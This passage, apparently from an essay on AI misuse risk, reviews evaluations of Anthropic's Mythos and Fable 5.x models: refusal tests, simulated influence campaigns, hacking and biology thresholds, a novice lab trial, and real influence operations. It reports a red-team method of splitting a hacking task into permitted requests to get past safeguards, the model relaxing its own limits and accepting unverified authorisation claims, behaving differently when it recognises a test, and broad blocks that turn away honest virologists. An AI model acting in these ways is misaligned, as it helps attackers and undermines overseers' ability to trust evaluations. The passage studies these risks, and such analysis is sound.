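The chat requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Most of the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades strictly and counted many such answers as failures, although a drug charity might give similar advice.

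On its own website, Anthropic adds standing instructions to the model's context that include safety rules. These instructions cut the share of unsafe answers from 5.33% to 0.47%. Developers who build their own products on the model don't have to include them.

Anthropic also had another model play a user who gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. In the conversations about influence operations, many requests looked like ordinary work, such as debugging code or sorting posts. Mythos 5.1 helped with the messages for a social media campaign but declined to schedule the coordinated posts or invent past activity for the accounts. Reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In a separate audit, it was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, like the one the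 spies of 2025 had used to get Claude's help.

Refusal rates may also make a model look safer than it is if it behaves better when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during behavioural audits. In 35% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.1, and 43% for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. These audits are separate from the refusal tests, and the awareness could have changed the choices in either direction. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating the direction or size of the effect.

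### Influence campaigns and hacking

In the influence test, the model ran two campaigns, each lasting several simulated weeks, on mock social media platforms, with tools to create accounts, post and track results. One campaign was meant to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and the other to inflame divisions between demographic groups with emotional messages. The simulation banned accounts and limited posting to test whether the model could adapt. The scores in the table are medians of eight attempts at the hardest level.

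Anthropic has two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally need several skilled people. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run the whole operation with less than 10% human oversight and can win people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between levels of ability, and Claude simulated the people the model tried to influence. These are fair reasons to withhold a verdict on persuasion, but they are not evidence that the model falls short of Tier 2. The finished version refused to run either campaign.

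The hacking tests showed a similar rise in ability, though in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 each found a flaw in about 79% or 80% of trials. Mythos 5.1 went on to take control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

Anthropic still places Claude Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two hacking tiers, for models that help with known techniques but depend on people to finish large operations. The higher tier requires full autonomy and new attack methods, and Anthropic says the model is getting closer to it. The 98% success rate on Firefox overstates the danger to someone browsing the web, because the test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences.

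### Two thresholds in biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model meets it if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

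In its summary, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 meets the CB-1 threshold. In the detailed assessment, it is less certain, calling this "difficult to say with full confidence", and treats the model as meeting the threshold as a precaution. In both, it concludes that the model does not cross CB-2.

The model looks very capable on the written tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did poorly at designing DNA that would assemble into a virus and also pass the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. It met every criterion for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that this last test predicts success in a real laboratory and plans to drop it.

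Specialists who worked with the helpful-only version were less impressed. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

In another exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but this is only their own guess at s₀, since no team worked without the model.

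The model's mistakes may matter more than its scores. It misjudged scale by a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures, and reassured users about practical obstacles until they challenged it. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. The people CB-1 is meant to cover, who have only basic training, may therefore gain less from the model than experts do.

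### The November release

Anthropic replaced both versions on 9 November 2026 with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again a single model with different safeguards. The new model is faster and cheaper. Anthropic had recently expanded the programmes through which organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Little changed for Fable, the public version. Anthropic says that Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 may all hand the same kinds of hacking request, such as building malware, to a weaker model.

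Mythos 5.2 did moderately better in biology but stayed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a new round of team exercises. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new.

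Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what higher result would have met the threshold. This is a good criticism because a company that hasn't fixed a number in advance can raise its standard a little with every model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so verdicts on older models may have been based on different wording.

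### From many skills to many misuses

One reason to worry about a model's broad skills is that nearly any skill can be used for some harm. Translation helps a fraudster reach victims in another country, and debugging helps someone running a network of fake accounts. A developer who makes a model better at such work makes it better for everyone, including people who misuse it.

Skills also combine. With m skills there are

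m(m − 1)/2

pairs, so ten skills make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Doubling the number of skills roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and larger groups multiply faster still. Most combinations are useless to an attacker, but nobody can check them all. The developer has to foresee every dangerous one, while an attacker needs only one that the developer missed.

An outside test of Fable 5.1 shows how this can happen. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get past the model's safeguards against hacking. The testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions they split the task into requests that the rules allow, such as fixing a flaw or explaining a feature, without revealing the target or the goal. Four of those sessions led to a working attack, but only with the help of a second, weaker model.

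Each answer complied with Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that checked only one conversation was unlikely to block it. Anthropic expects that weaker models would achieve comparable results by themselves, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. That is plausible because the attacks used publicly documented flaws, but Anthropic presents it as an expectation, not a test result.

The argument overlooks something that works in the defender's favour. A complicated crime has many stages and fails if any of them fails. Suppose there are five, and someone has a 50% chance at each of four and a 1% chance at the last. The overall chance is

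0.5⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 0.06%

A model that raises the four easier stages to 90% brings the total to about 0.66%, which is ten times higher but still below 1% because of the weakest stage. Broad ability is therefore less dangerous than it looks as long as an essential skill is missing. Mythos 5.1 seems to lack such a skill for new biological weapons.

By the same arithmetic, this protection could disappear suddenly. If a later model's chance of passing the last stage rose to 50%, the overall chance would jump to 33%, even though only one skill had improved. Mowshowitz expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and is not convinced that Anthropic's method would detect the change in advance.

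A developer also does not have to foresee everything. Anthropic blocks most virology questions from the public, so it does not need to imagine each harmful one. This turns away honest virologists too.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best direct test of whether AI helps beginners in biology is a randomised trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The novices attempted practical tasks that together model the work of recreating a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet, so the trial compared s₁ with s₀.

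Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

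The trial makes a large benefit to beginners in mid-2025 unlikely, but it does not rule out a moderate one. About nine people in total finished the core tasks, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also shows that inferring practical skill from written tests is risky, because a person can receive correct instructions and still contaminate the cells.

The trial's result cannot settle whether Mythos 5.1 meets CB-1, because the model appeared a year after the trial. The weaknesses Anthropic found support the same conclusion as the trial, because beginners are the least likely to notice a wrong dose or an unrealistic plan. Only a new trial with a current model could show how much has changed.

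### Two campaigns that used ChatGPT

The evidence on influence operations comes from real campaigns. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Both campaigns combined ChatGPT with older methods.

OpenAI says the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

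The claims and articles that spread furthest had more than generated text behind them, such as an organisation with real employees or an editor willing to publish. Creating accounts and posting on schedule, which Mythos 5.1 did so well in the simulation, may contribute little without an audience. The two cases cannot prove this, because OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects and may have missed more successful ones. An official denial also shows only that officials noticed a claim, not that people believed it.

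The evidence of real gain is much stronger for hacking, because agents helped to break into real organisations in the 2025 espionage campaign and the intrusions of 2026. A hacker doesn't need a laboratory or an audience, so ability in a test probably carries over more directly to real attacks. A high hacking score should therefore cause more immediate concern than the same score in the influence test, although a biological attack could do far more damage.

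### Defenders, other sources and narrower models

Developers reply that the same breadth helps people prevent harm. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says these models have helped defenders secure critical software and sped up the development of treatments. This is the company's account of its own products, and it does not compare the benefits with the harm from misuse.

The balance also depends on the field. A software company can send out a patch within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer to test and distribute. In hacking, Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to search source code, but not compiled programs, for flaws. This favours the defenders of private software, because outsiders rarely have its source code. It helps defenders of open-source software much less, because attackers can read that code too.

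Another reply is that much of the information is available anyway, so s₁ is hardly higher than s₀. Two findings give this some support. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the internet group did about as well on the core tasks, and Anthropic found that weaker models could match what the jailbreak behind the June shutdown had produced.

The reply is weaker where a new model can do what earlier ones could not. Opus 4.8 turned Firefox crashes into working attacks in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5.1 did so in 98%, which is a real gain for someone who would otherwise have Opus 4.8. The biologists' median score also means the model gave them more than a web search would. If a weaker model already provides some dangerous help, this may only be because a company released it earlier. The argument that each release adds little to the last could justify a long series of releases that together add a great deal.

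Restricting access can limit how much a stronger model helps attackers. In the hacking tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers intervened so consistently that Anthropic rates the model's performance as nearly identical to that of its fallback, Opus 4.8. This protection fails if someone gets past the classifiers, and it also denies the stronger model's help to defenders without special access.

Anthropic accepted broad restrictions on Fable 5 in biology because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". The company's August revision removed most of the blocks but kept virology and toxicology restricted, so most of the original blocks had affected work that Anthropic did not consider dangerous enough to restrict. Better classifiers can avoid those unnecessary blocks, but they cannot help a virologist whose legitimate question is the same as an attacker's.

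A developer could instead train a narrower model that never learned the dangerous subjects, but one of Anthropic's tests suggests this might not be enough. Mythos 5.1 received RNA sequences with numerical scores and almost no information about what they were. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. On prediction, it did better than at least 90% of the 57 people who had taken the test, all from the top of the field. Much of that work is data analysis and programming, so leaving virology out of the training might not remove the ability. A model that also lacked those general skills would be of little use to most customers.

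That leaves verified access, in which a virologist applies for Mythos through an approved organisation. The benefits then go mainly to people who can prove what work they do. Verification would not stop an outsider who steals a customer's access key, as some attackers did in 2026.
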